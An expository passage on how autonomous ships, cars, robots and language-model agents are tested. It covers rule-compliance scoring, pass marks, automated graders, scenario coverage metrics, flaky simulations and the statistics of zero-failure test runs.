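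Small margins are only meaningful if the recording is accurate. Heistand and Payne warn that the position reports that ships broadcast may be too imprecise or infrequent for scoring. *Staying on Spec* (2026) describes a way to calculate lower and upper bounds on the margin when the other ship's position and heading are uncertain. If the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive, it is impossible to tell from the data whether the ship kept the rule. Reporting only the midpoint would hide this uncertainty.

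### Conflicting rules and justified violations

The COLREGS describe encounters between two ships, so a ship that must give way to one vessel while holding its course for another may have to break one rule to follow the other. Similarly, a driver may have to cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist who falls in front of the car. A checklist that gave every rule equal weight would score crossing the line the same as hitting the cyclist.

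A heavier weight for collisions solves that case, but the designer then has to choose weights for all the other rules. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, object that changing a single weight can alter a ship's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict or audit. They prefer to rank the rules, so that a ship may break a lower rule when it has to do so to keep a higher one. Compliance with lower rules then cannot compensate for a collision.

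The law determines only part of the ranking. Rule 2(b) of the COLREGS allows a ship to depart from the other rules when that is "necessary to avoid immediate danger", so avoiding a collision comes first. But the COLREGS don't rank giving way to one ship against holding course for another. Lercher and colleagues leave those two duties unranked, and a regulator or manufacturer can add a preference later.

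They applied the ranking to seven simulated encounters of two to four ships. For each violation, a program checked whether the ship could have kept the rule by taking a different path while the others kept to theirs. The program classed the violation as forced if every path that kept the rule would have worsened compliance with another duty that was either more important than the broken one or unranked against it. In one encounter, three ships approached in a triangle, and each had to give way to one neighbour and hold its course for the other. All three turned to starboard, so each broke its duty to hold course. The program classed all 13 violations across the seven encounters as forced.

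This is more useful than a simple count of violations because it separates unavoidable violations from avoidable ones. But each ship in the simulations chose from a limited list of paths, and in one encounter the three ships had 36, 4 and 90 paths. A violation that looks unavoidable with 36 paths might be avoidable with a 37th, and a developer could excuse bad behaviour by leaving better paths off the list.

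Lercher and colleagues also tested whether the method could identify a ship that ignored the rules and went straight for its destination at full speed. It did in three of four cases. In the fourth, the rules required the ship to hold its course in its encounters with both other ships, so going straight ahead was legal. A scorer that uses only the ship's track can't distinguish it from a ship that follows the rules, and the difference might appear only in a later encounter where the ship has to give way.

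Emergencies are harder to score, because the scorer has to decide when a stand-on ship may stop holding its course and when it must act. Pedersen and colleagues put these moments at 7 and 5 minutes before a collision, and add a 2-minute limit that the other ship should never cross. They describe these values as examples, to be adjusted for ship type and location.

Krasowski and Althoff rank their emergency rule highest and the duty to hold course lowest, partly because a stand-on ship may become the give-way ship when the other vessel changes course. Pedersen and colleagues reply that this change of role could breach Rule 13(d), which requires an overtaking ship to keep clear until it is well past, however the bearing between the two ships changes. Even a ranking that looks uncontroversial can therefore rest on a misreading of the law that affects every score.

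The emergency rule has a further gap. Krasowski and Althoff can't formally check that a ship's last-minute manoeuvre minimises the risk of collision, because the COLREGS don't define what that means. Heistand and Payne's score and sea trials both leave this stage out. Scores therefore tend to be least informative about the moments just before a collision.

### Over-cautious behaviour

A ship can follow almost every rule and still be of little use. Krasowski and Althoff trained simulated ships by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. They penalised one group for breaking the COLREGS, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. In difficult encounters designed for the experiment, these ships reached their destination in 90.7% of runs and collided in 2.85%.

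The researchers then added a filter that blocked any action not verified as following the rules. Collisions and violations fell to zero, but the ships reached their destination in only 47.6% of runs. A score for compliance alone would have been perfect. Ships trained with the filter from the start also had no collisions or violations, and they reached their destination in 86.3% of runs. According to Krasowski and Althoff, the difference probably arose because adding the filter later pushed the ships into situations they had rarely or never met in training.

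The choice of encounters also had a large effect. In 49 encounters based on recorded traffic, adding the filter reduced the success rate only from 84.7% to 82.4%. A tester who used only those encounters would have thought the filter had almost no downside.

How violations are counted also matters. Before the filter, the ships averaged 2.24 violations per run in the difficult encounters. Krasowski and Althoff counted a failure to give way once per encounter, but a failure to hold course once for every 10-second step it lasted. A ship that failed to hold course for a minute could therefore add six violations to the total, while one that failed to give way added one.

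The Johns Hopkins score penalises over-caution only slightly, through its marks for distance and time. A ship that takes twice as long and travels twice as far as necessary loses half of each mark, or 1/13 of its total score. The MIT safety score does not penalise keeping too far away, since it gives full marks for any distance beyond the preferred one.

### Who sets the pass mark

Neither the MIT nor the Johns Hopkins paper gives a passing score for ships. Woerner and colleagues leave this to the evaluator or to a certifying agency such as the US Coast Guard. Heistand and Payne recommend further study of the question and suggest a comparison with people. The US Navy trains its officers in simulators, where instructors grade them. Researchers could first adjust the scoring until it agreed with those grades, then score many certified ship handlers, and finally test the software in the same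 scenarios.

This would base the pass mark on evidence, but it relies on instructors being able to judge what is safe. It would also compare ordinary competence more than accident rates, since a few hundred simulator sessions might contain no collisions by either people or software.

Pedersen and colleagues, at the ship-certification company DNV, do propose a pass mark for each rule, which is a margin above zero. In their demonstration, a ship meets one vessel head-on while a second crosses from its port side, so it should turn for the first and hold its course for the second. When the ship only turned to starboard, it passed too close behind the second vessel, and its margins towards that vessel included −0.13 for Rule 8 (action to avoid collision) and −1 for Rule 17 (the duties of a stand-on ship). When it sailed in a full circle before turning, every margin was positive, though its Rule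 8 margin towards the second vessel was only 0.01.

The ship that sailed in a circle got the full mark of 1 for Rule 17, which requires a stand-on ship to keep its course. The formula allows a stand-on ship to manoeuvre once the other ship is within 7 minutes of a collision, which may be why the circle didn't lower the score. An experienced mariner might still judge that the ship failed to keep its course.

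Passing still depends on judgement, most of which goes into choosing parameters such as the 7 minutes or the size of the area that a ship must keep clear, even though a pass line of zero sounds less arbitrary than one of, say, 0.8. The ship passed by only 0.01, so a slightly larger area would have made it fail. Pedersen and colleagues call their values suggestions and plan to refine them with traffic records, accident reports and interviews with navigators. Until a regulator fixes the parameters, a developer can choose them after seeing the results, so a claim that a ship passed means little unless the developer publishes the parameters.

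### Automated graders of language models

Scoring a language model also requires turning rules into something a program can apply, but there are no tracks or distances to measure. A developer may have a rule that the model must not encourage self-harm, or must not claim to have done work it hasn't. People can check a few thousand replies against such a rule. For millions, developers generally use an automated grader, often another language model that receives the rule and the conversation and returns a verdict. OpenAI, for instance, uses graders when it replays old conversations with a new model to forecast misbehaviour.

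Graders miss some bad replies and wrongly flag some good ones, and the effect on the measured rate depends on how common bad replies are. Suppose a grader catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones. If 10% of replies are bad, it will flag about 9.1% of all replies, which is close enough for most purposes. The table shows how it would grade a million replies if only one in 10,000 were bad.

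| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good replies | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The grader flags about 1,090 replies, so the measured rate is nearly 11 times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged replies are bad. Improvements are also hard to detect, because if retraining halves the true rate, the number of flagged replies falls by only 4%, from about 1,090 to 1,045.

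The developer could try to subtract the expected false alarms, but would need to know their rate very precisely. If the grader actually flags 0.09% of good replies and the developer assumes 0.1%, the million replies will produce about 990 flags. Subtracting the expected 1,000 false alarms leaves a negative number of bad replies. People would have to check well over 100,000 good replies by hand to tell those two false-alarm rates apart.

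Having people read the flagged replies takes much less work. After checking about 1,090, they would find the 90 bad ones, and the estimate would be only 10% too low. This assumes that people can recognise a bad reply, but they may miss, say, a subtle error in a long piece of code.

The missed replies are harder to deal with. In this example there are 10 among the nearly one million that the grader passed, so a person would have to read about 100,000 to expect to find one. In practice, the developer would estimate the grader's catch rate by testing it on bad replies that people had already collected, which are likely to be the more obvious kinds. If the model misbehaves in a way that the grader doesn't recognise, the measured rate for that behaviour will be zero, however many replies are tested.

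## Measuring how much the scenarios cover

The same set of tests can have several correct coverage figures, depending on what is counted, so a figure means little without the list it was measured against. Suppose a team tests an autonomous ship in one head-on meeting, one crossing and one overtaking, all by day in calm water. The three trials cover 100% of the main encounter types in the COLREGS. If the ship must also operate in moderate seas, rough seas and at night, the trials cover only calm water and daylight, two of the five sea and light conditions, or 40%. Combining every encounter type with every sea state and both light conditions gives 18 possibilities, of which the trials cover three, or 17%.

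Testers mainly count scenario types, ranges of single parameters, combinations of parameters, operating conditions or requirements. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, a review by de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), repeats two conditions that Alexander and colleagues set for a good coverage metric: it should be a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. Miles driven can't be expressed as a percentage because they have no upper limit, and neither can the number of failures found, because nobody knows the total. These conditions help a team decide when to stop testing, but they also favour short lists, which are easier to complete.

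### Scenario types and operating conditions

Many test cases start from recorded traffic, so situations missing from the recordings can also be missing from the tests. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes four formulas for finding such gaps. It sorts recorded scenarios into types, such as a cut-in, and tags them with details, such as a truck nearby.

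| Metric | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Tag-based | Whether each type occurs with each tag at least *n* times | Σ min(*n*, *N*) / (*n* × tags × types), where *N* is the number of scenarios with a given tag and type |
| Time-based | How much of the recording belongs to some scenario | Σ min(*n*, *M*) / (*n* × moments), where *M* is the number of scenarios under way at a given moment |
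| Actor-based | How many relevant road users take part in a scenario | Relevant road users in at least one scenario / all relevant road users |
| Actor-over-time | How much of the time they take part | For each relevant road user, moments in a scenario / moments when relevant, then averaged |

The "min" in the first formula prevents thousands of examples of one combination from making up for the absence of another.

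De Gelder and colleagues applied the formulas to more than 40,000 km of driving that drones had filmed at six places on German motorways. The 10 scenario types and 18 tags made 180 pairs, and each pair occurred at least 10 times, so tag-based coverage was 100% for *n* = 10. In their counts, nine pairs had fewer than 100 examples. For *n* = 100, these pairs were short by a total of 612 of the 18,000 examples required, so coverage was 96.6%.

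The gaps are all similar. Each of the nine pairs involves a vehicle alongside or another vehicle changing lanes, and in eight of them the car itself is also changing lanes. Two cars changing lanes at once is an obvious crash risk, yet these gaps lower the score by only a few points.

Time-based coverage was about 75%. In the other quarter of the recording, there was no other vehicle, or none whose behaviour fitted the 10 types. De Gelder and colleagues point out that adding the type "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise coverage to 100% without any more data. Two very broad types, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also raise it to 100%. Software that detects scenarios where there are none can raise coverage too.

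Lists of operating conditions raise similar problems. One method in the 2025 review scores each condition separately, so tests on a rainy day and a dry night would count as covering rain and darkness, even with no test on a rainy night. The list also describes the conditions the makers intend the system for, which may differ from those in which people use it.

Some researchers take their list of types from studies of human drivers. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, uses 95 types of conflict from a large American driving study. People label a small number of video clips, a model that processes images and text learns to label more, and a smaller model then learns from those labels. Counting this way takes little effort, but errors in the labels carry over into the coverage figure. Like the Michigan crash statistics,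 the list may also lack conflicts that only automated cars cause.

### Requirements

A team can also count the hazards or requirements that its tests address. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) tested an emergency swerve at a T-junction in 1,880 simulations, varying the speed, time to collision and road grip. They report 100% coverage of hazards, unsafe control actions and the parameter space. The steering strategies avoided a collision 81% of the time.

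The two figures are consistent, since some of the collisions may have been unavoidable and coverage measures only whether someone ran the tests. But a reader who sees only the 100% could easily mistake it for a safety result.

### Combinations of parameters

Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, say that developers usually argue that their tests cover factors one at a time, or interactions between two or three factors, because there are too many combinations to test them all. Ten parameters with five levels each make 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations, which would take 113 days to run at one per second.

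Covering every pair takes far fewer test cases. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. One test case covers 45 of them, one for each pair of parameters, so at least 25 cases are needed. In practice the number is somewhat higher because the cases can't cover every combination without repeating some. Engineers call such a set of cases a covering array, and they can build larger ones that cover every combination of levels for any three or four parameters.

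*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures. It is unclear how well that figure applies to a trained model, whose output may depend on many features of a scene at once. Still, *ComOpT* (2021) describes a tool that tested combinations of a few inputs on Baidu's Apollo driving system in simulation and found cases in which the car hit crossing pedestrians or could not make a simple right turn.

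Failures that depend on more parameters are harder to find. The table assumes ten parameters with five levels each, a failure that occurs only when certain parameters are at particular levels, and test cases drawn at random.

| Levels that must coincide | Share of all combinations | Chance that 50 cases find the failure | Cases for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 25 | 87% | 74 |
| 3 | 1 in 125 | 33% | 373 |
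| 4 | 1 in 625 | 8% | about 1,870 |
| 5 | 1 in 3,125 | 2% | about 9,360 |

Fifty random cases have a probability of 1 − (624/625)^50, or about 8%, of triggering the four-level failure. A set of 50 cases designed to include every pair could contain at most 50 of the 625 combinations of those four parameters, so its chance of including the one that causes the failure would also be no more than 8%, unless the designer had some idea where the fault was. The team could nevertheless report 100% pairwise coverage.

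Scenarios within the same level can also have different outcomes. When a car turned right into its path, Autoware crashed at a time to collision of 1.25 seconds but braked at 1.26. A tester who divides the time to collision into five levels would probably put both values in the same one. *Requirements-driven Test Generation* therefore combines covering arrays with a search through the continuous parameters.

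### Scenario types that nobody has recorded

A team can test every scenario on its list even though the list is incomplete. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats the question of completeness as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets of football stickers a child must buy to get the full set.

A team can sort its recorded scenarios into types and calculate how common each is. It then adds an imaginary type that nobody has recorded and gives it a small probability, *p*. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times to find how many draws are enough in, say, 99% of attempts. If the team has already recorded more scenarios than that without finding a new type, it can stop collecting.

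In one of their invented examples, a team has recorded 50,000 motorway scenarios of 45 types. If the imaginary type has probability *p* = 1 in 10,000, the simulation gives 46,561 as the number of draws needed, so the team has enough. When the imaginary type is much rarer than the others, a simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. The chance of missing it in *n* draws is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 1% after about 46,050 draws. For *p* = 1 in 100,000, this formula gives about 460,500 draws and the simulation gives 512,982, both far more than the team's 50,000.

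The calculation for the first case shows that if a type as common as 1 in 10,000 existed, the recordings would have had a 99% chance of including it. Hauer and colleagues conclude from this that there is a 99% probability that no unseen type that common exists, but that probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe beforehand.

Rare scenario types can add up, just as rare failures do. Suppose 1,000 unusual types each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, so together they make up 1% of traffic. A recording of 50,000 scenarios would, on average, contain about 393 of these types and miss the other 607. Hauer and colleagues' method would give some warning, because so many rare types in the data would raise the required number of draws far above 50,000, but it would not estimate the share of traffic made up of the missing types.

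A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the share of scenarios whose types are missing from a sample. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains that using sample frequencies as probabilities gives missing types a probability of zero. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing share is *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once and *n* is the sample size. One way to understand it is to imagine removing each scenario in turn and checking whether its type would then be missing, which happens only for types that occur once.

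In the example, about 303 of the 1,000 unusual types would occur exactly once, so the estimate is 303/50,000, or 0.6%. The true share is 607/100,000, also 0.6%, so about one scenario in 165 would be of a type missing from the list.

The estimate is much less useful for very small shares. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at roughly 0.6/*n*. For 50,000 scenarios, the typical error is about 0.35 percentage points in the worst case. This matters little if the missing share is 10%, but makes it impossible to tell one in a million from one in a thousand. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator can reliably keep its error small relative to the missing share, even with unlimited data.

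Both methods assume that the recorded scenarios are independent draws from the traffic the car will meet. But scenarios from one drive often resemble each other, and a long traffic jam may produce hundreds that are nearly the same. If overlapping clips recorded every unusual event twice, no scenario type would occur exactly once and the Good-Turing estimate would be zero. Hauer and colleagues also warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios that occur in mountains.

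The definition of a type matters as much. One of Hauer and colleagues' examples drew on earlier research in which people had chosen six types and assigned all the data to them, so no new type could appear. If each wording of a request to a language model counted as its own type, nearly every request in a log would occur once, and the estimated missing share would be close to 100%. Grouping the same log into 20 broad topics could reduce the estimate to zero.

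Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to situations that appear too rarely in the data. They measure the total probability of all states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. In 275 hospital admissions classified by diagnosis code, about 95% of the probability lay in codes with fewer than five examples. The figure was similar for data from wearable motion sensors when they divided activities finely by sensor angle and movement intensity, and lower when they used a coarser division. Because they use sample frequencies as probabilities, states that never occurred count as zero, so the true shares are probably higher.

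### Confidence from neighbouring cases

Even a single scenario type contains infinitely many possible test cases, so in the Behavioral Competency Test, Liu and colleagues treat a passed case as evidence about the cases around it. They give each case a risk, δ, and draw a neighbourhood around it with a radius of 1/δ, so a pass in a riskier case covers a smaller area. Their confidence is 1 minus the average chance of a hidden failure across the neighbourhoods. They look for the smallest number of cases that raises this confidence above a target, which was 95% for the 36 cut-in cases.

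Suppose only the gap between the cars varied. Four cases with a radius of 3 metres would cover the easy gaps of 6 to 30 metres, and two cases with a radius of half a metre would cover the hard gaps of 1 to 3 metres. Halving every radius would double the number of cases needed. With two parameters, it would quadruple the number, and with ten, it would multiply it by about 1,000, which is one reason to use few parameters.

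The 95% depends heavily on what the tester assumes about the neighbourhoods. The cut-in example assumes that the chance of a hidden failure around a passed case is zero. Under that assumption, Liu and colleagues' formula, taken literally, gives 100% confidence after one pass, because it averages only over the neighbourhoods of passed cases. The figure of 36 cases presumably comes from a further requirement that the neighbourhoods fill most of the space.

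Where neighbourhoods overlap, the formula multiplies the chances of failure that remain after each pass. Two passes that each left a 10% chance would together leave 1%, before an adjustment for risk. This treats the passes as independent evidence, but both could miss the same small fault.

Autoware's results give some reason to doubt that neighbouring cases behave alike. In Liu and colleagues' tests with an oncoming car drifting into Autoware's lane, four cases began between 2.18 and 2.28 seconds from a collision. One ended safely in all three runs, and the other three ended in a collision every time. These may not have been close neighbours, since cases with similar times can differ in distance and speed. More time did not reliably help, as all 12 runs that began more than 3.87 seconds away ended in collisions.

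The left-turn results suggest a deeper problem, which is that two test cases can have similar parameter values while the software is in quite different states. In every run where Autoware avoided hitting a car turning left across its path, it was already braking when the turn began, except for one run in which it had already stopped. In 102 of the runs that ended in collisions, it was still travelling at 5 metres per second with roughly 2 to 4 seconds to go. It then braked too late or, in 23 runs, not at all. The test varied only the starting distance and the other car's speed, and neither parameter shows whether Autoware is already braking.

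A learned system may also fail in small, isolated regions, as Autoware did when a car entered the roundabout at one particular relative position. If such a fault occupied 0.1% of the cut-in space, 36 evenly spread cases would have less than a 4% chance of hitting it. The faulty system would nearly always receive the same 95% certificate as a system without the fault.

These simulations bypassed perception, so they are weak evidence of how smoothly a trained perception system behaves. Li and colleagues tested four end-to-end autopilots, which are more relevant, and all four failed some easier versions of tests they had passed. A tester relying on neighbourhoods should at least run extra cases at random between the chosen ones. That would reveal large pockets of failure, though probably not one as small as 0.1%.

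### Frequency and severity

The main criticism of coverage percentages is that they usually give every item on the list equal weight. A failure that needs four particular levels occurs in 1 of 625 combinations, but that fraction is almost useless for predicting how often the failure will occur on the road. If the levels are independent, they coincide about once in 39 encounters when each is present in 40% of driving and once in 160,000 when each is present in 5%, yet the coverage figure is the same for both.

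Most failures can come from the small share of situations that a test doesn't cover. Suppose a test covers the situations that make up 99% of driving, and the car fails in those once per million encounters. In the remaining 1%, it fails once per thousand. Its overall rate is about 11 failures per million encounters, and 91% of those failures come from situations the test didn't cover.

One reply is to weight situations by exposure, meaning how often a car meets them. The 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues describes hourly estimates for each type of scenario, and a car-industry standard that grades exposure in classes, each differing from the next by a factor of ten. For exact values of speed and distance, researchers estimate a probability density. This becomes difficult with many parameters, so they often assume the parameters are independent, which can lead them to badly underestimate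 how often dangerous combinations occur. Rain, darkness and poor visibility, for example, occur together more often than independence implies.

If coverage is weighted by exposure alone, a situation that makes up 1 in 100,000 encounters would add only 0.001 percentage points, even if it usually killed someone. Pal and colleagues therefore also offer a version that multiplies each state's probability by a measure of the possible harm.

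In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026) weights conditions such as night, glare and partly hidden pedestrians by severity, exposure, difficulty of detection and the danger of over-reliance on the system. He scored 1,000 images from real driving and tested a pedestrian detector on the 200 with the highest scores. The detector missed at least one pedestrian in a risky condition in 98.5% of these, compared with 34.0% of 200 images chosen at random.

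This comparison is biased in the method's favor because an image counted as a failure only if it belonged to one of the chosen risk conditions, and 634 of the 1,000 images belonged to none. A random sample would therefore be expected to score at most about 37%, however badly the detector performed. The detector also missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random images and 87.3% in the high-risk ones. Because failures were so common, the experiment provides little evidence about how well the method finds rare ones.

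The lower miss rate in the supposedly harder images probably has to do with how the images were tagged. Hüger used the detector's own output to tag images with small, crowded or partly hidden pedestrians. An image in which the detector missed everyone would get none of these tags, so it would be less likely to be selected. Hüger acknowledges that the tags may share the detector's weaknesses.

Weighting also can't supply missing data. The 1,000 images included only two taken at night and three with glare. The high-risk selection contained both night images but none with glare. Hüger recommends reporting such gaps alongside the results, which seems more useful than reporting one weighted percentage.

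### Does higher coverage mean fewer failures in use?

The 2025 review identifies the validation of metrics as a research gap. Evidence that a method finds more failures in testing, such as that from *ComOpT* and Hüger, is not enough to validate a metric, because finding more faults does not necessarily make a system more reliable.

Researchers could test directly whether coverage predicts failures after release by measuring coverage the same way for several systems, or several versions of one, and comparing their failure rates. They would have to compare systems operating in similar conditions and account for the likelihood that a company with thorough tests also does better engineering. They would also need enough exposure to measure the failure rates, which for serious crashes could mean many millions of miles per version.

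Without such evidence, a developer can't convert a rise in coverage from 90% to 95% into an expected fall in crashes. The list of uncovered items is more informative than the percentage. In the German motorway data, the developer would see from the list that they need to look for more recordings of two vehicles changing lanes at once.

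## How many runs are needed, and what a clean record proves

A system that fails a test case 10% of the time will pass three runs in a row with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73, so a tester who stops after three runs has only a 27% chance of seeing the fault. The tester would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

### Why runs of the same case differ

Some of the variation comes from the system under test. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can get a harmless reply nine times and a harmful one the tenth. A car's software may receive a sensor reading a few milliseconds later in one run than in the next, and other road users never move exactly the same way twice. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists further causes for a simulated mobile robot, including arithmetic rounding, the order in which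 the simulator handles events, and message delays between components.

Simulators are supposed to remove most of this variation. With the random numbers fixed, the same case should give the same result every time. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2026) tested this in two widely used driving simulators. In CARLA, the same trained driving system drove 220 short scenarios ten times each. The number of rule violations changed from run to run in 96 scenarios (43.6%), and 46 of those produced three or more different results. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with different driving software, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave inconsistent results.

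In 217 of the CARLA scenarios, the recordings began to diverge within the first three sets of sensor data, before the driving software had done anything different, and the small differences then grew. In one cut-in scenario, the other car sometimes accelerated past the test car and caused a severe collision that ended the run. In other runs it stayed further back, and the test car recovered from a milder collision and finished the route. Osikowicz and colleagues also mention a known fault in how this version of CARLA detects collisions, so some of the variation may come from the scoring rather than the driving.

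*Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025), an earlier study with an older version of CARLA, found inconsistent results in 31.3% of 128 longer scenarios. In different runs of one scenario at a four-way junction, the car crossed safely, got stuck facing another car, hit that car, or got stuck and then hit both the car and a motorcyclist. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) also found that inconsistent results were common across five test set-ups.

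This makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If a failure appears in 30% of runs, a developer who reruns the case without changing anything will see it pass 70% of the time. A perfectly repeatable simulator would solve that problem, but it would show only one of the four endings at the junction, possibly the safe one.

### The zero-failure bound

If a system fails each run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually ask how large *n* must be for this chance to fall to 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

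*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

To show with 95% confidence that the failure chance is at most *p*, a tester needs *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) independent runs without a failure. For a failure chance of 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the tester needs 59 clean runs. Solving the same equation for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the highest failure chance that *n* clean runs leave open at the same confidence level.

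| Clean runs | Failure chance still possible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

ln(0.05) is about −3, and when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. The formula then simplifies to *n* ≈ 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After *n* clean runs, the failure chance could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

The 95% means that a system failing 5% of the time would complete 59 runs without a failure at most 5% of the time. This is easily confused with a 95% chance that a system with 59 clean runs fails less often than that. Suppose testers examine 100 systems, of which 90 fail 5% of the time and 10 never fail. About four of the bad systems will pass by luck, along with all 10 good ones, so about 30% of the systems that pass will be bad. How far to trust a pass therefore depends partly on what the tester knew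 beforehand.

Systems that are only slightly better than required will also usually fail the test. A system that fails once in 2,000 runs has half the failure rate that a limit of one in 1,000 allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 28,000 runs. A tester can allow some failures, but the test must then be longer. For the same limit of one in 1,000, it takes about 4,740 runs to allow one failure and about 6,300 to allow two.

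The tester has to set these numbers in advance. A developer who sees a failure, makes a change and restarts the count gets another chance to pass by luck. If none of the changes helps, a system that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 40% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure at least once in ten attempts.

### Repeated trials of vehicles, robots and agents

In the Michigan competency test by Liu and colleagues, Autoware completed all 108 cut-in runs without a collision. If the runs were independent draws from one set of cut-ins, Autoware's chance of a collision in that set could still be as high as 2.7%. But the test used only 36 different cases, each run three times. If the three runs of a case always ended the same way, the repeats would add no information, and the limit would rise to 8%. The correct limit for such a test lies between these two figures, depending on how much of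 the risk varies from case to case and how much from run to run.

Standard test methods for response robots, which emergency crews send into dangerous places, also require a set number of repetitions of each task. Thirty successes in a row would show, at 95% confidence, that a robot succeeds at least 90% of the time. That helps a crew choose a robot to climb stairs, but it is little evidence of whether the robot has a fault that appears once in 1,000 climbs.

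Having few trials also makes it hard to compare robot policies, the trained controllers that turn a robot's sensor readings into movements. Suppose one policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and another in 14 of 20. If two equally good policies had the same combined total of 32 successes in 40 trials, their results would differ by at least four successes about a quarter of the time.

Some evaluators of AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software, report the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task, often written pass^*k*. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The better-known pass@*k* counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, so this agent would score nearly 100% over eight attempts. Pass@*k* suits work where someone can check the attempts and keep the best one, while pass^*k* is more relevant to a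 customer who will rely on every attempt.

The average success rate doesn't determine pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. An agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the rest averages 50%, and so does an agent that solves every task half the time. Over eight attempts, the first scores 50% and the second scores 0.4%. Evaluators therefore have to repeat each task. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task, the chance that three attempts picked at random from those ten were all successes is (8 × 7 × 6)/(10 × 9 × 8), or 47%. The evaluator then averages this chance over all the tasks. With ten attempts per task, this is a reasonable measure of ordinary unreliability. But an agent that does something destructive once in 10,000 attempts would nearly always get the same score as one that never does.

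### Test mileage

The rule of three gives the crash-free distance needed to support a claimed crash rate. Michigan's human drivers crash about 3 times per million miles. To show at 95% confidence that a car crashes no more often than they do, a company needs about one million miles (3/0.000003) without a crash.

Traffic deaths are rare, at 1.09 per 100 million miles in America. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death.

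Real fleets have crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to estimate its crash rate to within 20%. The uncertainty in a count of *x* random events is about √*x*, so the relative error at 95% confidence is 1.96/√*x*. This error falls to 20% when *x* is (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 events. The table applies both calculations to their figures for human drivers.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles to match it | Miles to estimate it within 20% |
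|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |

A safer car has to drive further before anyone can measure how safe it is. By 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the rule of three, that record could not rule out a death rate about 200 times the human one. The 11 crashes were enough for a rough estimate of the crash rate, which is why developers often use minor crashes as a guide to serious ones. But a car could have few minor crashes and still be unusually likely to kill someone, for instance if it occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian while driving fast.

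### Conditions for using the bound

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that the system stays the same, and that the cases come up in the test as often as they will in use.

Suppose a developer tests a language model with 100 rewordings of each of 30 questions, making 3,000 requests in all. If rewording makes no difference to whether the model fails, the developer has really run only 30 tests, and a clean record leaves open a failure chance of up to 9.5%, instead of the 0.1% for 3,000 independent tests. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for doubt about independence by treating the chance of a failure straight after another failure as a separate unknown. They find that confidence based on assuming independence becomes increasingly over-optimistic as tests accumulate.

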